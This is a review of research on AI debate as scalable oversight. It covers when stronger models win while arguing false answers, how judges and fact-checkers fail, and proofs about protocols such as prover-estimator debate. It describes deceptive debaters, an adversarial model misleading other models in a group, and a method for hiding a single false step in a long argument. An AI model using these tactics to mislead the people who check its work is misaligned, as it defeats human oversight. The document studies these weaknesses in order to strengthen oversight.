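Versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo lost all six of the most lopsided matches under the GPT-4-Turbo judge. The weakest debaters in the tournament invented quotations more often, and the judge discounted unverified ones. A debater that fills its argument with fake evidence will lose on either side, even to an opponent that isn't especially persuasive. Even the result of the match between two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo may not reflect persuasiveness alone, since best-of-N sampling increased the number of genuine quotations for every model.

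The case for the pessimistic view is much weaker without GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the most lopsided remaining matchup, Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 sampling had an average win rate of 63.1% across the two sides against Claude 2.1 with a choice of two critiques. That average implies that it won at least 26% of debates on the false side, which would be unsurprising even between equally strong debaters. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, both with best-of-16 sampling, finished at 53.5% to 46.5%.

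But the tournament was not designed to match competent debaters of very different strength. For example, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 never met an unmodified Claude 2.1. Their ratings across all three judges, 141 and 0, predict that GPT-4-Turbo would have won about 69% of the debates. It would then have won at least 38% of its debates on the false side, which is too low a minimum to show whether it would have won most of them.

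Competence is also harder to separate from persuasion than the objection implies, because debating on QuALITY mostly consists of finding the right passage and quoting it correctly. With human judges, even GPT-4-Turbo often lost when arguing the true side because it chose its quotations badly. The objection is still a good reason not to generalize the GPT-3.5-Turbo results to debates between two models that both handle evidence well.

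### Weak models defending the official answer

Another experiment used no quotations and reported a win rate for only one side. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) turned exam questions into debates to keep models from scoring well by memorising answers. They took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro and removed the wrong options. One model defended the official answer. The other was told that this answer was incorrect, and it proposed and defended an alternative. Eleven models debated each other in both roles, for a total of 5,500 debates.

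The judge, GPT-4o, saw the question and the transcript but not the answer key. After two rounds, it could declare a winner or ask for another round. If it had not decided after five rounds, the side defending the official answer won, which favoured the truth.

The stronger model typically won 70–90% of the debates in a pairing. Cao and Zhao highlight the pairing of Mistral 7B, the weakest of the 11 models, with DeepSeek V3, the strongest. Mistral 7B won only 10% of the debates even when it was given the correct answer. DeepSeek V3 therefore won 90% while arguing the false side, which corresponds to a debater gap about 380 points larger than the truth advantage.

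Changing sides made little difference to the order of the models. When defending official answers, the top nine ranked in the same order as they did overall. When Cao and Zhao combined the two roles, all but one of the 55 pairings fitted a single ranking, and the exception was marginal. This is what one would expect if general ability decided most of the debates.

A model can also know the answer without being able to defend it. Cao and Zhao trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions, which raised its score on them from 50% to 82%, but it then did worse in debates than the original model. This supports the pessimistic view because a weak debater arguing the true side similarly has a correct answer without the understanding needed to support it.

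The 90% figure rests on about 50 debates and is probably higher than a stricter test would give. DeepSeek V3 could choose which wrong answer to defend, while in most debate experiments the researchers assign one. Any mistake in the answer key would count as a win for the wrong answer. Cao and Zhao also wanted verdicts based only on the quality of the arguments, whereas the judge in the QuALITY tournament was supposed to find the correct answer. GPT-4o got 72% of the original multiple-choice questions right on its own, so a judge that used its own knowledge more freely might have ruled for Mistral 7B in many debates.

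The competence objection applies here too. By itself, Mistral 7B answered 34% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 answered 74%, so on most of the questions Mistral 7B was defending an answer it could not have found. The gap is extreme, but people who rely on a weaker, trusted model to check a stronger one could face a similar one.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found a clear gap between newer models that were presumably all competent debaters. OpenAI's o3 won 76% of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash and more than 60% against every other model, with results averaged to cancel any advantage from speaking order. The study compares arguments for and against a model's own prior beliefs, not known answers, so it gives no win rate for the false side. Arguing for a believed position gave both o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash a fairly small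 advantage, and the size of this advantage did not follow the models' overall persuasiveness. If the advantage of arguing for the truth behaved the same way, it would not grow to offset a stronger opponent's lead.

### Persuasion in groups without a judge

Persuasive models have also been tested in a different kind of debate, in which several models discuss a question and try to agree. In *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues placed one adversarial model in such a group. It used confident, coherent and misleading arguments instead of technical attacks on the other models' prompts. The group's accuracy fell by 10–40%, and agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30%.

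Best-of-N sampling and retrieval of supporting documents each made the adversary's flawed arguments more credible, even when the retrieved material was poor. Kraidia and colleagues found that adding more models, adding more rounds, or giving simple defensive instructions did not reliably solve the problem.

These results show that a persuasive model can pull others away from correct answers, but they do not measure how often a debater wins when it argues for the false answer. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier experiment of this type. In these experiments, the models read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds, and their final answers determine the group's accuracy. The adversary therefore succeeds by persuading the other models, which are meant to cooperate and are not specifically assigned to oppose it.

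A judged debate prevents that kind of conversion. Carro and colleagues, for example, instructed debaters not to concede or abandon their assigned statement, and to point out flaws in the opponent's reasoning. The judge always hears someone argue for the correct answer, even if they argue badly. The adversary in the *Scientific Reports* study also had a different goal from the rest of the group, so the damage it did cannot be attributed to a difference in ability alone.

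One group experiment comes closer to a judged debate because a single model makes the decision. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had a representative model weigh the views of its peers, some of them adversarial. They varied the number of adversaries, their ability relative to the representative, and the length and style of their arguments. More capable adversaries lowered the representative's accuracy. This fits the pessimistic view, but the representative also faced pressure from the number of adversaries, which a judge hearing one debater on each side does not.

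Other group experiments suggest that weaker models can also influence stronger ones. *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration* (2023) describes early "mismatched debates" on commonsense questions, which paired ChatGPT with GPT-4 and LLaMA with ChatGPT. The pairs did better than the weaker model alone but worse than the stronger one, so the weaker model did some of the persuading. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), accuracy sometimes fell during discussion even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models often gave up correct answers to agree with their peers.

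A model can also be persuasive despite being one of the less accurate in its group. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* counts how often each of three models changed another's verdict about a photograph of a plant. GPT-4.1 changed Qwen-VL's verdict 882 times, while the reverse happened 145 times. Grok-4.20 changed Qwen-VL's verdict 324 times and revised its own in only 1.3% of cases, although it was one of the less accurate models. Benchmark scores may therefore be a poor guide to which of two models will win a debate when arguing the false side.

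## The view that the judge matters more than the debaters

A false answer wins a debate only if the judge misses what is wrong with it. Some researchers therefore think the outcome depends less on who is debating than on what the judge can check. Carro and colleagues open their paper with the trial lawyers' maxim that a case is "won or lost in jury selection." On this view, a careful enough judge should reject a false answer even when a much stronger debater defends it.

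Experiments usually test this view by keeping the two debaters equally strong and changing the judge, and they show that the judge can make a large difference. They also show that giving a judge more to check can backfire, and that a judge who appears to be checking may only be trusting the right debater.

### The same debaters before a large judge and a small one

One 2026 experiment used questions about invented places, so no judge could know the answers in advance. The researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 describe three fictional continents, then generated 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade strengthened or weakened one of two rival powers. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question three times, for 318 debates in all. The judge was either a third copy of the same model or the much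 smaller Llama 3 8B, and neither could read the description.

The false side won 1.9% of the debates before the 70B judge and 18.6% before the 8B judge. Since the debaters were the same, the difference comes from the judge. The Elo formula converts a false-side win rate f between equal debaters into a truth advantage:

T = 400 × log10((1 − f) / f)

That gives about 685 points with the larger judge and about 256 with the smaller one.

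The 1.9% is surprisingly low for a judge that knew nothing about the subject. The wording of the answers may have helped the judge. In the blockade question, the correct answer cites a 60% loss of toll revenue and a date by which iron output had overtaken bronze, while the wrong answer has no figures. The published results include no run in which the judge saw only the question and the two answers, so it is hard to say how much the debates contributed. The researcher also wondered whether the 8B model was too weak to judge such questions however good the arguments were, and whether the 70B debaters were too weak to construct a subtle false case.

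### Why a few fact-checks made both judges worse

In the same experiment, judges could check a claim by asking another copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which had the description, whether the text supported it. The checker was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

| Fact-checks allowed | False-side win rate, 70B judge | False-side win rate, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
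| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (39 debates) | not tested |

The 8B judge made about nine more errors after one fact-check, which could be chance. The 70B judge's errors rose from about six to 28, which is much harder to attribute to chance. With 20 checks, the 70B judge made no errors, though the sample was small.

The researcher read the debates that the judges had decided correctly without fact-checks but incorrectly with them, and found two main causes. In the first, the judge asked about a correct or nearly correct statement from the honest debater, and the checker answered "no". For example, one judge asked whether an authority had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The description recorded the payment but did not mention whether anyone disputed it, so the checker should have answered "not addressed". Its "no" made the honest debater look dishonest.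 This kind of mistake accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new errors.

About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors had a different cause. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the false side, got a "yes", and took this as support for that side's answer.

A better checker would fix many of the larger judge's errors. The smaller judge's errors are more worrying for the view that checking protects judges, because the checker gave the right answer but the judge had asked about the wrong claim. Verified quotations in the QuALITY debates could mislead judges in the same way. With only one or two checks, a judge needs to know which claim the answer depends on, and a weak judge is least likely to know that.

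### Critics on code, logic and mathematics

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, studied how judges use criticism when they can see the whole problem. Kenton and colleagues found that debate had mixed results in this setting. One model proposes a solution, and a second copy acts as critic and decides whether to agree. A weaker model from the same family then judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

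Their first results covered five pairings of debaters and judge, on competition programming and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Debate improved on consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three pairings, depending partly on the judge's instructions, and made no measurable difference in the other two. A June 2026 update added olympiad-level mathematics, bringing the total to eight combinations of task and models. Debate improved on consultancy in five of them.

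The points are on a scale called macro-F1, which penalises judges who approve almost everything. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", P is the share of such verdicts that are right, and R is the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. The score for one verdict is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its score for rejecting solutions is zero.

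Elasky and colleagues count the first five rows below as gains. The "solution alone" column is for a judge who saw the proposed solution and no further argument.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution alone | Accuracy gain, debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 | 10.8 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 10.9 points |
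| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 | 7.6 points |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 | 2.5 points |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 | 5.0 points |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 1.5 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 | 1.3 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.6 points |

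The mathematics results are weaker than the count of five gains suggests. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did slightly better with the solution alone than with a debate. Debate beat consultancy because consultancy made the judge worse, probably by persuading it to accept wrong solutions. The three gains on logic and code are more convincing because debate beats the solution alone by at least 15 points in each.

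A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 could favour debate even if the judge was guessing, because consultancy makes judges approve more often. Elasky replied that this could explain only about one point of the 14-point gain on the larger Qwen code pairing. Plain accuracy also rises in all five rows, though by far less for Qwen on mathematics.

### Checking the criticism or repeating it

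Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

Of the five original pairings, the three that improved met both conditions and the other two met neither. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying solutions, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than one point better than its judge.

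Two programming debates illustrate the second condition. In one, the program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The program set the lower limit for this total at n, the number of nodes, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge reran the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge wrote a new test case, found that the program failed it, and changed its verdict.

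In the other debate, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the correct output was 1. The critic identified the problem input but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss-20B judge wrote a table of test results that included a special case for zero, which the program did not contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence. The judge presented its verdict as a check of the code but had not traced through it.

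Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus label transcripts to measure how often judges did their own checking. In full debates, the three judges that benefited had done so for at least 91% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% of the time in debates, so the critic's presence seems to have made it check less. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. No person had reviewed the labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for small labelling errors to explain.

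The two conditions are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that five pairings are very few. Because the conditions held or failed together every time, the data can't show whether both are needed. A judge with a poor critic may also have little reason to check the claims it receives. Every judge came from the same family as its debaters, so they may share blind spots. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, whose judge and debaters were also similar to each other, warns that people overseeing superhuman AI may run into different kinds of failure.

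### A better judge of the same debates

If the judge matters most, a better judge should reach more accurate verdicts from the same transcripts. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the larger Qwen code pairing by replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model, the same size as the debaters. Macro-F1 rose from 0.661 to 0.801 when the judge saw only the solution, and from 0.692 to 0.805 with consultancy. With debate it barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837.

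The likely reason is that the smaller judge was already getting most of its accuracy from the critic. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge scored within three points of the critic. Later rounds added almost nothing, and judges who saw only the critic's opening did as well as those who read the full exchange. The critic therefore seems to limit the outcome more than the judge does, which is evidence against the view that debaters matter less.

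The results are even more awkward for debates in which the critic was wrong. The table shows the judge's recall, which is roughly how often it reached the right verdict.

| Debaters / judge | When the critic was right | When the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

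Some of the drop must come from harder problems, since those are the ones critics tend to get wrong. Still, Elasky and colleagues concede that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to work through the solution themselves. The high checking rates do not rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts, and a judge who carefully confirms true criticisms may still accept false ones.

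These critics were free to agree with the proposer, and none was trying to mislead the judge. The same commenter argued that the set-up was closer to an elaborate grading system than to adversarial debate. It therefore doesn't measure how often a debater arguing for a false verdict wins. Assigning a critic to defend a false verdict would be a much harder test of whether the judge is checking the arguments.

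### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues assigned false answers, used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides, and compared human judges with eight AI models. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 correct answers from 92 people. The full set of 507 human judgments also covers consultancy, group discussion and other conditions.

Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group had started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. It finished about nine points above the consultancy group, a difference that could easily be due to chance with groups of this size. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence than the comparison between the two groups.

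The AI judges were usually far more accurate than the people before the debate, and they gained less from it. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below chance, after debates between two equally strong models. Accuracy also fell for Claude Sonnet 4, from 85.3% to 78.9%, and for the two remaining open models, but none of these drops was statistically significant. The other three proprietary models changed by about three points or less.

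The judges' prior beliefs strongly affected their accuracy. When instructions gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false general belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debates to 8.1% after them. With a true belief, it rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. The debates thus tended to strengthen whichever belief it had been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a false belief more often, improving from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if they heard strong reasons, so some of these results may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

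Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps judges most when it gives them information they lack, and less when it has to change their minds. This fits the QuALITY experiments, where the judge has no way of knowing the story. They also suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate, with Claude Sonnet 4 too close to Opus and Gemma too far below it. Human judges don't fit this pattern well, since they benefited even though the researchers estimated that they were furthest from the debaters. The researchers call the idea tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

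Adding judges helped only in some cases. When Carro and colleagues combined human votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Expanding panels of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference. Copies of one model can all make the same mistake, and a majority vote then preserves it. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models.

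### When the debaters are unequal

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested weak judges on debates between models that differed in accuracy. GPT-4o debated Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 debated Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers selected hard exam questions on which the two models disagreed and one was right. Each model defended its own answer for five turns, and either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B judged the debate.

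The judges picked the correct answer in 49.2% of debates on average. The more accurate model in each pair was right on 64.6% of the questions, so a judge who always sided with that model would have done much better. Judges also did better, at 57.0%, when they read each model's case separately, without any exchange between the two.

Jiang and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that a judge with no ability picks between the two answers at random, and that accuracy never falls as ability rises, so even the weakest judge should be right about half the time. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the judges were right between 33% and 44% of the time. Unless they often chose a third answer, they preferred the false side more often than not, which suggests that weak judges can be misled as well as confused.

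The researchers also compared debate with a cooperative format in which the models may change their answers. With the weakest judges, the cooperative format beat debate by 6.3 points, but with stronger judges it did slightly worse. This supports the view that debate needs a capable judge. But the results do not separate questions the stronger model got right from those it got wrong, so they cannot show whether a better judge resists a stronger model that argues for a wrong answer.

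A better judge can increase both the advantage of arguing for the truth and the advantage of being the stronger debater, so it will not necessarily make truth matter more than debater strength. In the fictional-worlds debates, the truth advantage was much larger with the larger judge. But in Khan and colleagues' tournament, Claude 2.1's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo was also larger with the stronger judge, at about 320 points with GPT-4-Turbo compared with about 150 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar difference with single consultants, whose strength affected GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge but made little difference to Qwen-2.5-7B's.

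A better judge helps the weaker truth-teller only if the truth advantage grows more than the stronger debater's lead. With the two leads above, the truth advantage would have to rise by about 170 points to keep the false-side win rate unchanged. If it rose from 100 to 200 points, the stronger debater would win 67% of its false-side debates with the better judge, up from 57% with the weaker one. If it rose from 100 to 400, the rate would fall to 39%.

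## The view that the rules can protect a weaker honest debater

A strong debater can beat a weak one partly because the judge weighs two whole cases, so better writing and selection of evidence help on either side. Some theorists want debates to end instead with one small claim that the judge can check, so that a false claim fails however well a debater argues for it. An honest debater would then need enough skill to reach that claim, and any further skill on the other side would not help.

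The case for this view rests on mathematical proofs in which a debater's strength means its computing power. Proofs published since 2023 show that the rules can protect a weaker honest debater, but only for certain kinds of argument and under conditions that few real debates meet.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a large software change that one model has written and another reviews. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function line by line, and the reviewer disputes the line that calls a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

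*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a similar method for long computations. The model defending the answer states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through. Its opponent picks the half it thinks contains a mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. Twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one, which the judge checks.

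If the prover's answer is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake at every stage, so the challenger can always steer the debate towards a false step. If the prover is honest, there is no false step to find. But the challenger has to know which half to pick, and the 2018 proposal assumed it would by giving both debaters unlimited computing power.

### A hundred steps and one hidden flaw

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, in tests with human debaters on physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

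Suppose a false conclusion depends on 100 steps, exactly one of which is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. The honest challenger can only pick a step at random, so on average it finds the flaw in one debate out of 100. In the other 99, the judge checks a true step and the false side wins. If the debate is repeated, the challenger needs 69 independent random picks for an even chance of hitting the flaw and 299 for a 95% chance, by which time the judge could have read all 100 steps.

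Such arguments are easy to construct, at least in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false: "A implies F" if A is true, or "A" if A is false. The liar then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new statement each time. Each round doubles the number of steps but still leaves only one false, so after seven rounds there is one false step among 128. The liar never needs to know which step is false, so this tactic can work even between debaters of equal strength.

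The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. In the physics debates, some honest arguments reached about 30 claims before they were half expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single claim. An expert might suspect an opponent's argument, but only from experience that was hard to explain to a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. The argument must therefore be short enough to search, or robust enough that its conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong.

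### Doubly-efficient debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids hidden flaws by making the prover write out every step in a form that a person could judge. The challenger then points to one allegedly false step, and the judge checks only that step. In the 100-step example, the challenger can now read all the steps and recognise the false one.

If checking the answer takes T steps, an honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to T log T, only a little more than doing the work without a debate, even against a liar with unlimited computing time. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. If human judgement always gives the same verdict on the same step, the honest debater is certain to win.

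Extra ability does not help a dishonest debater, because the debater still has to write a false step somewhere, and its opponent can test each step against what a person would say. Debaters can also question separate copies of each other that have not seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder for either one to change its story later.

Human judgements vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of their result for uncertain verdicts. Their example is a review of research on caffeine and learning. The prover excludes one experiment and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the challenger disputes the prediction, raters examine the experiment, and the prover wins if their verdicts come close enough to it.

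In this version the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. A majority vote over 101 independent debates would raise that to about 98%. The number of judgements still doesn't grow with T, provided that small errors in individual verdicts have a limited effect on the final answer. But it can be very large, and even in a favourable case the published formula requires about 20 million samples of one disputed judgement. That figure probably reflects what made the proof convenient more than what a working system would need.

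The more serious limitation is the length of the written argument. A model may answer a question using shortcuts learned in training, but an argument that people could follow might be as long as the training data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the doubly-efficient paper, explains that breaking the argument into subproblems would save most of this work but bring back hidden flaws. It proposes letting the challenger set related problems to test whether the prover can solve problems of that kind, and gives cases where this works and where it fails.

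### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol in which the honest side can win without locating the flaw in its opponent's argument. The challenger becomes an estimator, which only has to judge how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those, including how they depend on one another.
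3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim. The debaters repeat the process until they reach a claim that the judge can check.

The prover earns rewards by exposing errors in the estimates. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 80%, but its figures for the subclaims imply 60%. A prover who said 80% was too high gains in proportion to the 20-point difference, and one who said it was too low loses the same amount. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the implied probability. The estimator's reward is always the opposite of the prover's.

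In the 100-step example, the honest estimator can say that exactly one step is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each step then has a probability of 99%, while the conclusion has a probability of zero. If the prover picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Its expected gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

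The prover's expected gain is also zero if it says that 99% is too high, so a prover that cannot find its own flaw gains nothing by hiding it.

The difficulty is that a dishonest estimator can give the same figures when all 100 steps are true. The honest prover can then gain only 0.01 by picking any step, which is a poor reward for being right. To rule out such cases, the theorem requires the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

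probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly wrong. An argument from many independent studies is more stable. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

Stability has a large effect on the minimum reward. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of three, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4, but 1/100,000,000 when ρ is 100.

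Without stability, the protocol still stops a dishonest prover from benefiting, but an honest prover with a delicate argument can lose. A debater on the false side could win as the estimator when the correct answer depends on, for example, a long mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might submit computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for less precise claims. Their July 2026 revision also corrects an error in the original theorem caused by the 2025 version's definition of stability.

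### What "comparable computation" requires

An honest prover has a guarantee against an estimator of any strength, as long as it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. An honest estimator has no such guarantee against a stronger prover. The theorem shows only that a successful estimator exists whose size is at most proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

Here q is the number of subclaims per round, n is the length of the question, d is the depth and η is the extra reward the prover might still obtain. The part that depends on q is 128 for two subclaims and about 10.7 billion for ten, so the protocol is practical only with very few subclaims per round.

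This estimator can also use the prover's abilities at every step of its calculation, so "comparable" means having all of the prover's abilities plus some additional computing. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes similar debaters, and that a stronger or very different prover could make arguments the estimator could not defend against. The soundness theorem therefore fits self-play much better than a debate with the weaker model as estimator.

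Even when the debaters are equally strong, the proof gives no practical way to find the winning estimator, because it constructs one through corrections that require the true answers, which nobody would have. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the estimator may lose on particular ones. Barnes, commenting on the same announcement, praised the technical work but said the protocol did not solve the examples that first led her to describe the problem.

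### Honesty on every question

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), protects a weak challenger much better. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and answers each one. If the challenger shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues there until the judge can check the claim.

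Suppose a prover says that 66 of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and that a majority is enough. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must fail to support it, so checking one of them at random finds a false subclaim about a quarter of the time. If the prover claims only 50 supporting papers, one error would overturn the majority, and a random check might find it only 2% of the time. The rules reject that argument as too sensitive to a single error.

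This rule is based on a measure called fractional block sensitivity. The challenger gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight for all the subclaims is the argument's sensitivity, which equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. The challenger then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. Since the false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, and all the subclaims together have a total of at most ρ, the chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ.

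Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 64. An honest prover with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject an answer, and about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching a false one. By comparison, an exhaustive check of a three-level argument with 99 subclaims at each branch would cover about 970,000 claims at the bottom level.

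The challenger only has to calculate the weights and choose at random. It does not need to know which subclaims are false, and the guarantee holds against a prover of any strength. Honesty is also a dominant strategy on each individual question, so it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, and the guarantee holds only on average.

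| Honest debater | What it must be able to do | Strength of liar covered |
|---|---|---|
| Either side in doubly-efficient debate | Write out or check every step | Unlimited |
| Prover in prover-estimator debate | Answer every subclaim in a stable argument | Unlimited |
| Estimator in prover-estimator debate | Match the prover's abilities, with extra computing | Similar to its own |
| Prover in the 2026 protocol | Answer every subclaim in an argument of low sensitivity | Unlimited |
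| Challenger in the 2026 protocol | Calculate weights and choose at random, many times over | Unlimited |

The 2026 protocol relaxes the need for evenly matched debaters but, like all earlier theory, it treats human judgement as a black box. Debaters can ask for verdicts on individual claims but can't rely on any pattern connecting one verdict to another. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better under that assumption. With m human verdicts, the difference between how often a checker accepts a true argument and how often it accepts a false one can be as small as m/ρ^d. They conclude that theorists will have to drop the assumption if debate is to handle more sensitive arguments.

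### What the proofs predict for real models

The experiments on unequal debaters do not test these theorems. In the QuALITY tournament and the exam-question debates, judges read free-form transcripts and ruled on the whole exchange. Debaters did not have to commit to a list of steps, and the verdict did not depend on checking one of them. Claude 2.1's large lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore doesn't contradict the proofs. The proofs also give no reason to expect GPT-3.5-Turbo to do better in that format, where a dishonest debater can be vague, change the subject or misrepresent its opponent.

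The debates about fictional continents come a little closer to testing this view, because judges could have individual claims checked. True but irrelevant claims often misled the smaller judge. A recursive protocol should prevent this, since everyone agrees in advance how each subclaim affects the answer. It would not prevent the larger judge's most common new error, which came from a check that returned a wrong result.

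Wrong verdicts on single steps are a serious problem for the theory. If people reliably accept some false statement, a liar can build its argument on it, and a stronger liar is more likely to find such a statement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when human judgement is wrong on some questions. Buhl and colleagues make reliable human input a key assumption of their safety case, along with evidence that training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.

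The one direct attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate did not get far enough to test this view. Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on QuALITY questions in *When Debate Fails*, with larger models checking the final claims. The smallest model's accuracy as an estimator stayed around 60%, and its prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

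Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. A simpler explanation, that the models were too weak to break down an argument or estimate probabilities, fits their results just as well. They kept the debates shallow and did not test hidden flaws. Both debaters also started as the same model, so the experiment provides no evidence about debaters of unequal strength.

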